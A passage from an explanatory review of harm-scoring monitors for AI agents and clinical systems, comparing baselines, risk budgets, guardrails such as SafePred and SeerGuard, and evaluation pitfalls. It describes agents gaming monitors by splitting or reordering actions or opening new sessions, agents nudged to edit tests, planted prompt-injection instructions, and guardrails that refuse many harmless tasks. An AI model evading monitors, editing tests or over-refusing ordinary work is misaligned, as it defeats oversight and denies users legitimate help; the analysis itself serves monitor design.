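The ten step scores in the deletion example add up to the score for the whole task, but step scores often don't. Suppose an agent deletes a document and then its only backup. If the forecast at each step assumes no further deletions, the first deletion scores zero because the backup still exists, and the second is scored for the whole loss. If the agent deletes the backup first, deleting the original is scored for the whole loss instead. A baseline fixed at the start gives the same total in either order, but doesn't show which deletion to block.

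*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the effect of a single step depends on what came before. In one experiment, a coding agent had up to six attempts at each problem. After each of the first five failures, the researchers randomly sent the agent either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The message raised the probability of a violation by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth, although the margins of error overlap.

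These figures hold the agent's history fixed up to the message. Sawarni and colleagues explain that adding up such single-step effects won't generally give the effect of following a rule from the start. For example, a rule might send the message only to agents that have already received one. If the rule is followed from the start, no agent gets a first message, so the rule has no effect, however strongly a repeated message would influence an agent.

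*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) draws a similar distinction for testing. Restarting a run from the beginning discards its history, so the result doesn't measure the effect of changing one action in the original run. An auditor checking a stepwise score should therefore resume the run from a state saved just before the action.

### Charging for the running total

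Chen's insurance-style scheme combines both branch points. It compares each action with a safe default at that moment, but it also keeps a running total that the agent can't reset. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proves that, under certain assumptions, splitting an action into smaller ones doesn't make it cheaper. The charge for one action is

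charge = Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

where E is the exposure so far, such as the dollars refunded today, ΔE is what the action adds, and Φ turns total exposure into a price. Each charge starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate terms cancel:

sum of charges = Φ(E at the end) − Φ(E at the start)

For example, let Φ(E) = E²/10,000. A single $500 refund incurs a charge of 25 units. If the agent makes ten $50 refunds, the charges rise from 0.25 for the first to 4.75 for the last and also add up to 25. A scheme that didn't count earlier refunds would charge 0.25 each time, or 2.5 in all.

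The proof applies only within an underwriting boundary, which is the set of actions that the contract counts together. A boundary might cover one company's refunds in one currency over a rolling period. The monitor must observe the exposure and update it before pricing the next action. Past actions inside the boundary must affect the expected loss only through E. A count of deleted files fails this test, because deleting two copies of the same document can be far worse than deleting spare copies of two different ones. An agent may then be able to lower its total charge by choosing the order of its actions.

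An agent can also get around the result by crossing a boundary, such as by opening a new session, relabeling its refunds or routing them through another agent. If the period is one day, it might make one $50 refund a day for ten days and incur only 2.5 units. The paper suggests combining accounts under common control and linking related types of action, but these are contract design choices that the proof doesn't cover.

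The scheme's risk budget limits the total differently. The gate subtracts a high estimate of each action's toll from the budget until the budget runs out. With a budget of five points and exact estimates, five of the ten deletions would run. If the gate estimated each toll at 1.25 points to be safe, only four would run. If there is a 95% probability that none of the estimates is too low, the total toll of the actions that run has at least a 95% probability of staying within the starting budget.

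That condition is hard to meet when the agent adapts to the gate. An agent that has learned which actions get low estimates will propose more of them, which breaks the assumption behind ordinary conformal prediction. According to the paper, this situation generally requires other versions of the method.

Because the scheme never reduces an agent's running total, an agent that deletes a file and then restores it ends with the same total as one that leaves the file deleted. This prevents an agent from offsetting a dangerous action with a series of easy improvements, but it also gives the agent no credit for undoing its own changes. Naiff and Goel describe a training penalty that does give this credit. The penalty at each step is the change in distance from the baseline, so the total depends only on the state in which the agent ends up.

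### When an earlier action has spoiled the baseline

A late branch point can make an agent look helpful for limiting damage that it caused. Suppose an agent installs a faulty update in a shop's payment system, and the monitor fails to predict the fault. Two hours later, the update is about to cause $100,000 in wrong charges, and the agent proposes closing the shop for the day, which would cost $20,000. Closing saves $80,000 compared with doing nothing at that point, so the harm score is zero, but the shop still ends up $20,000 worse off than if the agent had never touched the system.

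Both comparisons are correct, but they serve different purposes. Blocking the closure because of the $20,000 would cost the shop another $80,000. Nobody can now prevent the update, so the baseline for deciding on the next action should branch from the present. The comparison with the start is a reason to pause the agent afterwards and have someone review its work. Neither comparison shows that reinstalling the old version costs only $1,000. The monitor needs a best-path baseline that branches from the present to find that option.

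A risk budget doesn't solve this by itself, because it adds up risk estimates that the gate calculates one step at a time. If the estimate for the update was too low, the closure adds nothing to correct it. The monitor has to revise the update's score once the fault is found, or keep a separate forecast that begins before the agent's first action. *DreamGuard* similarly separates the two questions, with one score for the immediate hazard of the proposed action and another for the risk of the run so far.

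## Estimating what would have happened and checking the estimate

A harm score compares the predicted results of two courses of action, such as sending an email and saving it as a draft. The monitor has to forecast both results before the action, but only one course is taken, so its designers can check only one forecast against what happened. If the monitor blocks the email, for example, nobody finds out what sending it would have done.

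### Three ways to estimate the other course

The most direct method is to simulate both the action and its baseline from the same starting point and with the same random events, as Vaskov and colleagues did with road friction. Sharing the random events makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose an action carries a 5% risk and its baseline 4%. With 1,000 separate runs of each, the typical error in the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference. If the runs instead share their random events, and every run that goes wrong under the baseline also goes wrong under the action, only 1% of the pairs differ and the typical error falls to about 0.3 points.

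This works only if the simulator models the world's rules correctly, including how other people react. The shared events must also be ones the action wouldn't have changed, such as a gust of wind. Another driver's decision to brake may not meet this condition, because the driver could be reacting to the action.

If no simulator exists, designers can train a world model on examples of what followed past actions. Its forecasts are reliable only for situations and actions like those in its training data. This is a particular problem for baselines in which the agent waits or declines, because recordings of software agents may contain thousands of clicks but very few examples of either.

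The remaining method is to compare records of people or systems that took each course, after adjusting for differences between them. The slow part, fitting the statistical model, happens in advance.

| Method | What it assumes | What has to happen before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator replay | The rules are right, and the random events would have been the same | Running both courses |
| Learned world model | The training data cover this situation and both actions | At least one model call per course |
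| Estimate from records | The records include everything that affected both the choice and the outcome, and similar cases took both courses | A quick calculation |

The time available for the estimate depends on the action. A car at 80 km/h covers 22 metres in a second, so a braking monitor has to finish within a fraction of a second. A coding agent or a doctor entering a prescription can usually wait a few seconds, and an audit can run overnight.

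### What two software monitors predict

SafePred, the guardrail for computer-using agents, gives its world model a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the current plan, the safety policies and up to seven recent steps. The long-term part of its forecast describes whether the action would advance or stall the task, create an irreversible obstacle, or lead away from the goal, rather than listing future screens. Chen and colleagues chose this design because errors build up when a model predicts one screen after another. If errors are independent, a model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time will predict ten in a row correctly only about 60% of the time.

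The SafePred paper tests its method on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the agent. In OS-Harm, the agent works on a desktop computer and may cause damage through its own carelessness or by following instructions that an attacker has planted. WASP tests how agents respond to instructions planted on websites. HarmonyGuard, the strongest competing method in these tests, checks actions against safety policies without forecasting their results.

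| | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: followed the safety policies | 87% | 93% | 99% |
| OS-Harm: completed the task | 22% | 24% | 35% |
| WASP: followed the safety policies | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

The evidence for long-term forecasting is thinner than these figures suggest. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The unguarded agent already followed the policies on 41 of them, and SafePred raised this to 44. The number of completed tasks rose from 10 to 11. (Chen and colleagues print 35% as the completion rate for the long-term tasks, but that is the rate for all 100. Their other results imply 25%.)

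Forecasting also added little when the guardrails only had to label recorded actions from WASP as safe or unsafe. SafePred labelled 90.6% correctly and flagged 4.5% of the safe ones, while a safety classifier that makes no forecast labelled 89.4% correctly and flagged 2.5%. Much of SafePred's advantage may therefore come from the feedback it gives the agent. That feedback takes time, and the average run with SafePred lasted about three times as long as one without a guardrail.

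*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor for agents that operate a phone. It refuses openly malicious requests at the start. Then, before each tap or swipe, a world model uses the screenshot and proposed action to describe the next screen in words, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. An unsafe label ends the task, whereas SafePred lets the agent try again. In one test, a post in a photo app contained a planted instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares. SeerGuard stopped the agent from opening a trading app, while the same underlying model without SeerGuard's training labelled that step safe.

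Yu and colleagues tested the monitor on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. They summarise the results in weighted scores, which imply the following rates without and with SeerGuard:

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
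| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented most of the dangerous completions, but with it the agents refused between a sixth and a quarter of the harmless tasks. Yu and colleagues describe this loss of usability as minimal, which is hard to accept. The training labels may be part of the reason for the refusals. In one of their examples, the user asks an agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the label for pressing the checkout button is "unsafe" because the payment is unauthorised.

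SeerGuard's forecasts are also imperfect. On a separate test, its world model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people. Each check of an action took about 1.65 seconds.

### What a second forecast would require

Neither monitor forecasts a baseline. SafePred can score several candidate actions, but it compares each score with a threshold, not with the other scores. The tests used one candidate at a time. SeerGuard does not forecast what happens after a refusal.

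SafePred comes closest to estimating an inaction baseline when the agent proposes stopping. In one example, an agent had to indent some lines of code, but a planted message told it to stop immediately, and it proposed giving up. The world model forecast an unchanged screen and an unfinished task, and it gave stopping a risk score of 0.8. The designers could request a forecast of stopping alongside every proposed action and use it as that baseline.

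A useful comparison would take more than one extra call to the model, though. The designers would also have to choose the baseline action, the continuation policy and a horizon well beyond the next screen. They would need to put both forecasts on a common scale, because subtracting one list of policy violations from another doesn't give an amount of harm. For SeerGuard, even a one-step comparison would take about 3.3 seconds if the two forecasts ran one after the other, or twice the computing power if they ran in parallel.

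*MobileDreamer* (2026) suggests that looking further ahead is feasible on phones. Its world model predicts the parts of several future screens that matter to the task, which improved several language models' results on a benchmark of Android tasks. But better task performance doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate enough to measure harm.

When a monitor subtracts one risk forecast from another, the errors in both affect the result. If each forecast is typically off by 3 percentage points and the errors are unrelated, the difference is typically off by 4.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference is typically off by only 1.3, because most of the error cancels. Using the same model for both forecasts helps when it makes the same mistake in each, such as misjudging how valuable a file is, but not when it predicts the effects of clicking much more accurately than the effects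 of waiting.

### Why records can make a useful drug look harmful

Medical records cover millions of real decisions, but doctors make those decisions for reasons that often affect the outcome too. If doctors give blood-pressure drugs mainly to the patients they worry about most, patients who take the drugs may have more heart attacks than those who don't, even though the drugs prevent some. Statisticians call this confounding by indication.

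Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, show how badly it can mislead. They used PREDICT-CVD, a study of 453,451 people in New Zealand primary care, to predict each person's risk of hospital admission or death from cardiovascular disease within five years. They then estimated in three ways how the risk would change if patients with untreated high blood pressure started medication, or if smokers quit. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the intervention reduces the risk.

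| Method | Starting blood-pressure drugs | Quitting smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Change the patient's details in the prediction model | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Estimate the effect from the records, with weighting | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Use the effect from published research | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The weighting gives more influence to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. This makes the treated and untreated groups alike on every factor in the adjustment, but it can't correct for unrecorded factors.

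For the drugs, the two methods give opposite answers about whether treatment helps. The median risk was 3.9% without the drugs. With them, it was 4.5% based on the weighted records and 2.9% based on the published trials. A monitor built on the records would warn doctors against a treatment that reduced risk in trials. Lin and colleagues call the increase implausible and say it is almost certainly due to confounding that the weighting didn't remove. The effect estimate from the records is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (0.69 to 1.62) that includes the trial result.

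The three methods roughly agree for smoking. A designer who tested a method only on smoking might well trust it for drugs, where it fails.

Treatment that starts during follow-up causes a different error. Lin and colleagues used the ordinary prediction as the risk without treatment, but they acknowledge that many patients in the records started treatment later, so the prediction is of the risk under usual care.

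Suppose half of a group of untreated patients have a 16% risk and the other half 4%, for an average of 10%. The high-risk half soon start a drug that cuts their risk by a quarter, to 12%. The average in the records is now 8%, and a model trained on them gives 8% as the risk without the drug. Applying the drug's effect again gives a risk of 6% with treatment, but the correct figure is 7.5%.

Trying to fix the error by no longer counting patients once they start the drug makes it worse in this example, because mainly the low-risk half remains and the estimated risk falls toward 4%. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) points out that this fix assumes starting treatment is unrelated to the patient's risk. The review found only 13 studies of ways to predict outcomes under a chosen treatment, and described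 methods for checking such predictions as "still in their infancy".

### Testing a plan that not every patient followed

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death if a patient never receives a transplant. Many patients in the test records did receive one, so their outcomes can't be compared directly with the prediction. Testing the model only on the other patients isn't fair either, because they may have been healthier to begin with.

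*Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) offers a solution that uses each patient's data only until the patient departs from the plan. Patients who stay on the plan receive extra weight to stand in for similar patients who left it. The weight is one divided by the probability of still being on the plan, given the patient's condition so far.

Suppose 100 patients are the same age, and 50 are severely ill and 50 mildly ill. A model that uses only age predicts a 40% risk of death without a transplant for each of them, which is the correct average for the group. Doctors can see how ill each patient is, and they give transplants to 40 of the severely ill patients and 10 of the mildly ill ones.

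| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a transplant | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Deaths among them | 6 | 8 | 14 (28%) |
| Weight per patient | 5 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted deaths | 30 | 10 | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Without the weights, the model appears to overstate the risk by 12 points. With them, the test correctly finds no error on average.

The method assumes that the records include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, that the model calculating the weights is correct, and that every kind of patient had some chance of staying on the plan. If doctors had given transplants to all 50 severely ill patients, no weighting could have shown how many would have died without one. When Keogh and Van Geloven broke these assumptions in simulations, their method became biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons it was still less biased than testing only on the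 patients who had followed the plan.

They applied it to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years.

| | No transplant | Transplant now |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Actual risk divided by predicted risk | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Ability to rank patients by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.75 | 0.56 |

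Both forecasts were about right on average, but testing both showed that the model was much better at ranking patients by their outcomes without a transplant than by their outcomes with one, where it did little better than chance. Someone allocating a liver could therefore be reasonably confident about who is in most danger without it, but much less confident about who would do best with it.

### Why trial averages only limit the share harmed

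Richens and colleagues' two treatments have the same survival rates but harm different numbers of patients, so averages alone can't give the share harmed. They do limit it, though. If 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it, a trial is equally consistent with either column below, or with anything in between:

| Out of 100 patients | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
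|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 50 | 30 |
| Live only because of the treatment | 30 | 50 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 0 |

A harmed patient has to be among the 50 who would live untreated and also among the 20 who die when treated, so there can't be more than 20. If p₀ is the survival rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, the limits are

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ share harmed ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

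Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that no tighter limits are possible from such averages, however many patients take part.

More information about each patient can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test splits the patients into two equal groups. In one, survival rises from 10% to 80% with treatment, so between 0% and 10% of the group are harmed. In the other, it falls from 90% to 80%, so between 10% and 20% are harmed. Average survival is still 50% without treatment and 80% with it, but the overall share harmed now lies between 5% and 15%. Kallus shows that the range shrinks to a single number only if, within every group, at least one of the two courses always has the same result.

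A monitor can compare the range with its limit on the share harmed. If the limit is 25%, the treatment passes without further analysis. If the limit is 10%, the averages aren't enough to decide, and the designers need more patient data or an extra assumption. A simulator that reuses random events produces a single figure, but only because its builders chose how those events carry over from one course to the other, and the trial can't confirm that choice.

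*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the extra assumption explicit. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, it assumes that a patient's results under the proposed action a and the reference action a′ follow a joint bell curve with a correlation ρ, which the designers choose. The harm rate is then

harm rate = Φ((r(a′) − r(a)) / σ), where σ² = σ(a)² + σ(a′)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(a′)

Here r is the average outcome of an action, σ(a) and σ(a′) measure how widely the outcomes of the two actions vary, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. Suppose a drug improves the average outcome by 1 point, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 points with or without it. The estimated harm rate is 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5, 13% if it is 0.9 and zero if it is 1. Data on single outcomes cannot determine ρ, so the paper recommends trying a range of values.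 It also assumes that the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result.

The paper then multiplies the harm rate by a penalty, subtracts the result from the outcome, and learns a treatment policy from the adjusted records. On data from 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, a policy that ignored harm had an outcome score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With a penalty of 5 and ρ at 0.5, the score fell to 5.09 and the harm rate to 10.9%. At that penalty, the harm rate stayed between 8.1% and 11.3% as ρ varied from 0 to 1. But the paper reports the same 26.8% for the policy that ignored harm at every value of ρ, although by its own formula that figure should change too, so the results don't establish how much the measured harm depends on ρ.

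### When a correct alarm looks false

Once a monitor is in use, it starts to remove evidence its designers need. When it blocks an action, no one can observe what the action would have done. If an alarm leads someone to prevent the harm, the record shows an alarm followed by no harm, just as it would for a false alarm.

Suppose a hospital monitor flags 100 patients, and 60 of them would have deteriorated without extra care. Staff respond and prevent 50 of those cases. Only 10 of the 100 deteriorate, so the monitor appears to have been right 10% of the time instead of 60%. If its developers then retrain it on these outcomes, it will learn that patients like these are safe and stop flagging them.

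Silent running avoids this by hiding the alarms from staff. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. From January to June 2024, a model predicted at each of 1,052 admissions how long the child would stay. Staff couldn't see the predictions, so they couldn't affect care. The researchers compared the predictions with the actual stays month by month.

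Length of stay isn't a measure of harm, but the same design would work for a harm predictor that uses default continuation as its baseline, because the hospital observes what happens under usual care. The design wouldn't test a forecast of what happens if staff do something else, and it can't establish whether showing the alarms would help. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, also distinguishes checking predictions silently from measuring how they change decisions and outcomes. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, hospitals still have no formal guidance on silent trials, and researchers report them inconsistently.

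To measure the effect of the alarm itself, evaluators can have the monitor score every case but show the alarm in only a random subset. The cases without an alarm show what would have happened without one, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups is the effect of alerting. Clinicians may apply what they learn from alerts to other patients, so randomising whole wards or hospitals is often better. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* calls this the gold standard for decision-support systems but notes that evidence from such studies is still scarce. The Nairobi study of AI Consult combined randomisation with silent running.

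Neither method is acceptable if the monitor is fairly sure that someone is about to be seriously hurt. Designers can still randomise borderline alarms and use other checks for severe ones. If the monitor blocks a software command, they can run it on a restored copy of the system, provided the copy includes everything the command would have affected.

Expert review works for almost any alarm, including those about events too dangerous to reproduce. But experts have to estimate what would have happened, as the monitor did, and they may disagree, as the physicians in the Nairobi study did. Reviewers should see only what was known at the time, without the monitor's output. They should also review some actions the monitor didn't flag, because reviewing only alarms can't reveal harms it missed.

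*AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent trials with estimates from past records before starting an expensive randomised trial. The same order makes sense for harm predictors, because a monitor that fails a silent trial can be ruled out without a randomised one.

### Why most alarms can be false

Serious harm is usually rare, and this makes even an accurate monitor raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 1% of the others:

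| | Harmful actions | Acceptable actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Passed | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about 8% of the alarms are true. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were harmful instead, the same monitor would raise 900 true alarms and 90 false ones, so 91% would be true.

Benchmarks often contain a far higher share of harmful cases than ordinary use, which hides this problem. Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard's world model on 102 unsafe and 102 safe recordings of phone tasks. It flagged about 81 of the unsafe ones and 41 of the safe ones, so about two thirds of its alarms were true. At the same rates, 10,000 tasks with 10 harmful ones would produce about 8 true alarms and 4,000 false ones.

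In the example with 10 harmful actions, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% for half the alarms to be true. Few monitors could achieve this in one step, but a second check can help. If it kept 8 of the 9 true alarms and cleared 90% of the false ones, about 10 false alarms would remain. One possible second check is to forecast the baseline, which would clear actions that are risky in absolute terms but no worse than the alternative.

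A monitor can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. The one in the original example raises about 11 false alarms for each harm it catches. That is worthwhile if a false alarm wastes a few seconds and a missed harm destroys a database, but not if each false alarm cancels an operation or people see so many that they stop reading the alarms.

The rarity of harm also limits what a test can establish. At this rate, a silent run of 1,052 cases would contain about one harmful case, and a run of 10,000 would contain only ten. If the monitor caught nine of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 55% to almost 100%, so the test could barely distinguish a poor monitor from an excellent one. False alarms are much easier to measure, because the same run would contain 9,990 acceptable actions. To measure missed harms with similar confidence, designers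 have to add harmful cases from past incidents or simulations and report those results separately from the results for ordinary use.

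## Worked examples: the same decisions scored against each baseline

Even with exact forecasts, we would still have to choose a baseline. The four decisions below and their figures are invented. Every forecast in them is correct, so only the choice of baseline can cause an error.

- A car finds an obstacle in its lane and proposes braking without steering. The next lane is empty. The risk is of a serious crash.
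- An agent that needs disk space proposes deleting a backup folder, which a scheduled script would delete tonight anyway. The risk is of losing data the company needs.
- A patient may have a blood infection. The hospital's standing protocol would start antibiotics now, but a decision-support program proposes waiting two hours for test results. The risk is of death.
- A hospital proposes an urgent operation. The risk is of death within 30 days. A specialist centre gets better results but has no free bed.

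| Risk of harm (%) | Proposal | Inaction | Default continuation | Best path | Human demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 20 | 90 | 95 | 2 | 25 |
| Delete the folder | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Wait two hours | 16 | 16 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| Operate | 10 | 40 | 30 | 4 | 11 |

The harm score is the risk of the proposal minus the risk of the baseline, in percentage points. Scores above 5 trigger the alarm and are in bold.

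| Decision | Inaction | Default continuation | Best path | Human demonstration | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | −70 | −75 | **+18** | −5 | Stop, and steer instead |
| Delete the folder | **+7** | 0 | **+7.5** | +1 | Stop |
| Wait two hours | 0 | **+6** | **+7** | +3 | Stop |
| Operate | −30 | −20 | **+6** | −1 | Allow |

The right answers come from an imaginary review panel that would stop an action if whoever was on the spot could have done something more than 5 points safer. This rule is close to a best-path baseline limited to real options, so the results favour the best path. If the panel had asked only whether people usually do much better, it would have allowed all four actions, and the human baseline would then appear to make no errors. The table is therefore more useful for seeing why errors happen than for ranking the baselines.

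### Why each error happens

The inaction baseline misses two harms. If the car does nothing, it coasts into the obstacle, so almost any action looks good by comparison. Waiting two hours is itself inaction, so the monitor compares the delay with itself and calculates zero harm.

The inaction baseline catches the deletion only because "inaction" here means that neither the agent nor the script deletes the folder. If the designers had defined it as only the agent doing nothing, the script would still run, the baseline risk would be 8%, and the alarm would not go off.

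Default continuation misses the car for much the same reason as inaction. It misses the deletion because the script would cause the same loss a few hours later, even though somebody could still stop both the agent's deletion and the script.

With the human baseline, the predictor misses all three harms. Most drivers also brake in their lane, slightly later than the car does. The company's engineers routinely delete old backups after a quick look. The hospital's clinicians often start antibiotics late, so the risk under their care is 13%, about halfway between the risks with prompt treatment and with a two-hour wait. If the baseline were a clinician who followed the protocol, the risk would be 10%, the score would be +6 and the alarm would sound.

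Only the best-path baseline raises a false alarm, because it compares the operation with one that relies on a bed that doesn't exist. Once that option is removed, the operation is the safest course left and scores zero.

### The operation over one day

Suppose the monitor counts only deaths within a day. Most surgical deaths in this example come early, so the operation now carries an 8% risk, while doing nothing carries 2%. The score against inaction changes from −30 to +6, and the alarm sounds. Both forecasts are still correct and only the horizon has changed, so the horizon causes this false alarm. If both risks grew evenly from the first day to the thirtieth, the alarm would stop by day two, and the operation would have the lower risk by day six.

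Real treatments can show the same reversal. *Short- and long-term survival after open versus endovascular repair* followed 7,805 Polish patients who had surgery for a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. Within 30 days, 0.5% had died after open surgery and 0.2% after a less invasive repair from inside the artery. Over the whole study, 4.6% and 6.4% died. A monitor with a 30-day horizon could therefore favour the less invasive repair, while one with a longer horizon could favour open surgery. The patients who had the less invasive repair were older on average, so these figures don't prove that open surgery is better in the long run. *Early Mortality of Prostatectomy vs. Radiotherapy as a Primary Treatment* found a similar pattern in prostate cancer. Early mortality was higher after surgery than after radiotherapy, but the difference later evened out and eventually reversed.

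Designers should therefore choose the horizon before looking at any scores, and make it long enough to include the harm that the action is meant to prevent. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics* (Xu and Mansmann, 2026) uses a three-year horizon to compare transplants with chemotherapy for a form of leukaemia. The risk of death often surges just after a transplant and then declines, so a horizon of a few weeks would count mostly the harm the transplant causes.

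### Choosing a baseline in order

Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a default. But each error in the table has an identifiable cause, and a designer can check for those causes one at a time:

1. Is anyone obliged to act? If so, doing nothing is not an acceptable standard, and the monitor also has to run when the system proposes nothing. Skip to question 3.
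2. Is doing nothing safe over the relevant horizon? If so, use inaction.
3. Is the present course already harmful, meaning clearly riskier than something else that is possible? If not, use default continuation.
4. Is a better option really available in time? If so, use the best such option.
5. Are the human records competent and comparable? If so, use them.
6. Can the monitor estimate the chosen baseline well enough? If not, move on to the next suitable baseline. If none is left, use a limit on absolute risk or ask a person.

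| Decision | What settles the choice | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Carrying on means a crash, and the next lane is empty | Best path | **+18** |
| Delete the folder | Nobody has to delete it, and keeping it is safe | Inaction | **+7** |
| Wait two hours | The hospital has to treat, and its protocol is nearly the best option | Default continuation | **+6** |
| Operate | The present treatment is dangerous, no better option is available, and similar hospitals have good records | Human demonstration | −1 |

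The procedure gets all four decisions right, but this isn't evidence that it works in general, because the questions were made to fit these cases. The first question needs no forecast, the next two need only a few, and the fourth needs a search through the alternatives, so the questions that take less work come first. Human records come late because a monitor that started with them would have passed everything in the table.

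Designers can settle the questions about duties and records in advance for each type of action. Whether a bed or a lane is free changes from hour to hour, so the monitor has to look that up. The designers still decide in advance how these facts determine the baseline.

Duties often depend on local custom. Beckers and colleagues compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, with one who leaves no tip in a European country where nobody expects it. Only the American waiter has a plausible claim to have been harmed. They also imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human reader would probably have found, while the hospital argues that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes under that policy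 count. A monitor's designers have to choose between such baselines before the system is used.

The fifth question has a useful precedent in railway law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lets a company justify a change to a railway by comparing it with a "reference system". That system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and connections to other systems, and similar operating and environmental conditions. The same tests suit human records, although the rule doesn't cover AI monitors. Records of the clinicians who start antibiotics late would fail the first test, because their hospital's protocol no longer allows that delay. Records from a company that keeps three copies of everything would fail the test of similar conditions if the agent's company keeps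 only one.

### When a small error changes the verdict

The regulation also requires that minor changes in the assumptions behind a risk estimate not significantly change the safety requirements. The invented table would do badly by this standard. Five of its six alarms have scores between 6 and 7.5, so raising the threshold from 5 to 8 would leave only the car's alarm.

Forecast errors matter just as much as the choice of baseline. The antibiotic delay scores +6 against default continuation. If the monitor's forecasts of the two risks are each typically off by 3 points, with unrelated errors that follow a bell curve, the score will fall to 5 or below about 40% of the time. The monitor would then miss the harm even with a suitable baseline.

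Records of delays can also introduce a consistent error. Suppose doctors plan to wait two hours with 100 patients. Four die during the wait, and 12 of the other 96 die later, so the true risk of the plan is 16%. An analyst who looks up patients given antibiotics after two hours will find only the 96 who survived the wait, and will calculate a risk of 12.5%. The score against default continuation then falls from +6 to +2.5, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

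Statisticians call this immortal time bias, because patients must survive the delay to be counted in the delayed group. Xu and Mansmann face it with transplants, which some patients become too ill to receive. They avoid it by comparing the plans from the day of the decision and counting everyone who started on each plan, including those who never received a transplant. A monitor that scores any kind of waiting should do the same.

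### Combining baselines

A designer who can't choose a baseline might calculate all four scores and combine them. The alarm could sound if any score exceeds 5, or only if all of them do. A compromise is to require at least two.

| Rule | Alarms | Missed harms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction alone | Folder | 2 | 0 |
| Default continuation alone | Antibiotics | 2 | 0 |
| Best path alone | All four | 0 | 1 |
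| Human demonstration alone | None | 3 | 0 |
| Any score above 5 | All four | 0 | 1 |
| At least two scores above 5 | Folder, antibiotics | 1 | 0 |
| All scores above 5 | None | 3 | 0 |

The "any" rule gives the same results as the best path alone. Every score for a decision uses the same risk for the proposal, so the baseline with the lowest risk always gives the highest score. If the monitor has identified the best path correctly, no other baseline can have a lower risk, and the other three comparisons never add an alarm. For the same reason, the "all" rule compares the proposal with the riskiest baseline, so one terrible alternative, such as letting the car coast into the obstacle, is enough to prevent an alarm.

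Industrial engineers face a similar choice when they connect several sensors to an automatic shutdown system. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives formulas for how often such a system will shut a plant down for no reason. For two identical sensors, they are

either sensor can trigger a shutdown: 2λ

both sensors must agree: 2(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

Here λ is how often one sensor gives a false signal, T is how long a repair takes, and β is the share of false signals that affect both sensors at once. Suppose each sensor gives one false signal every ten years, repairs take three days and β is 10%. The plant then stops needlessly about once every five years if either sensor can stop it, but about once a century if both must agree. However, according to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, requiring both sensors to respond doubles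 the chance that the plant fails to shut down in a real emergency.

Nearly all the remaining false shutdowns in this example come from the βλ term, the errors that both sensors share. The four harm scores share a much larger source of error because they all use the same forecast for the proposal, so they are not independent evidence about the action. If the monitor overestimates the operation's risk by 10 points, every score for the operation rises by 10. The scores against the best path and human practice then both exceed 5, and the "at least two" rule gives a false alarm.

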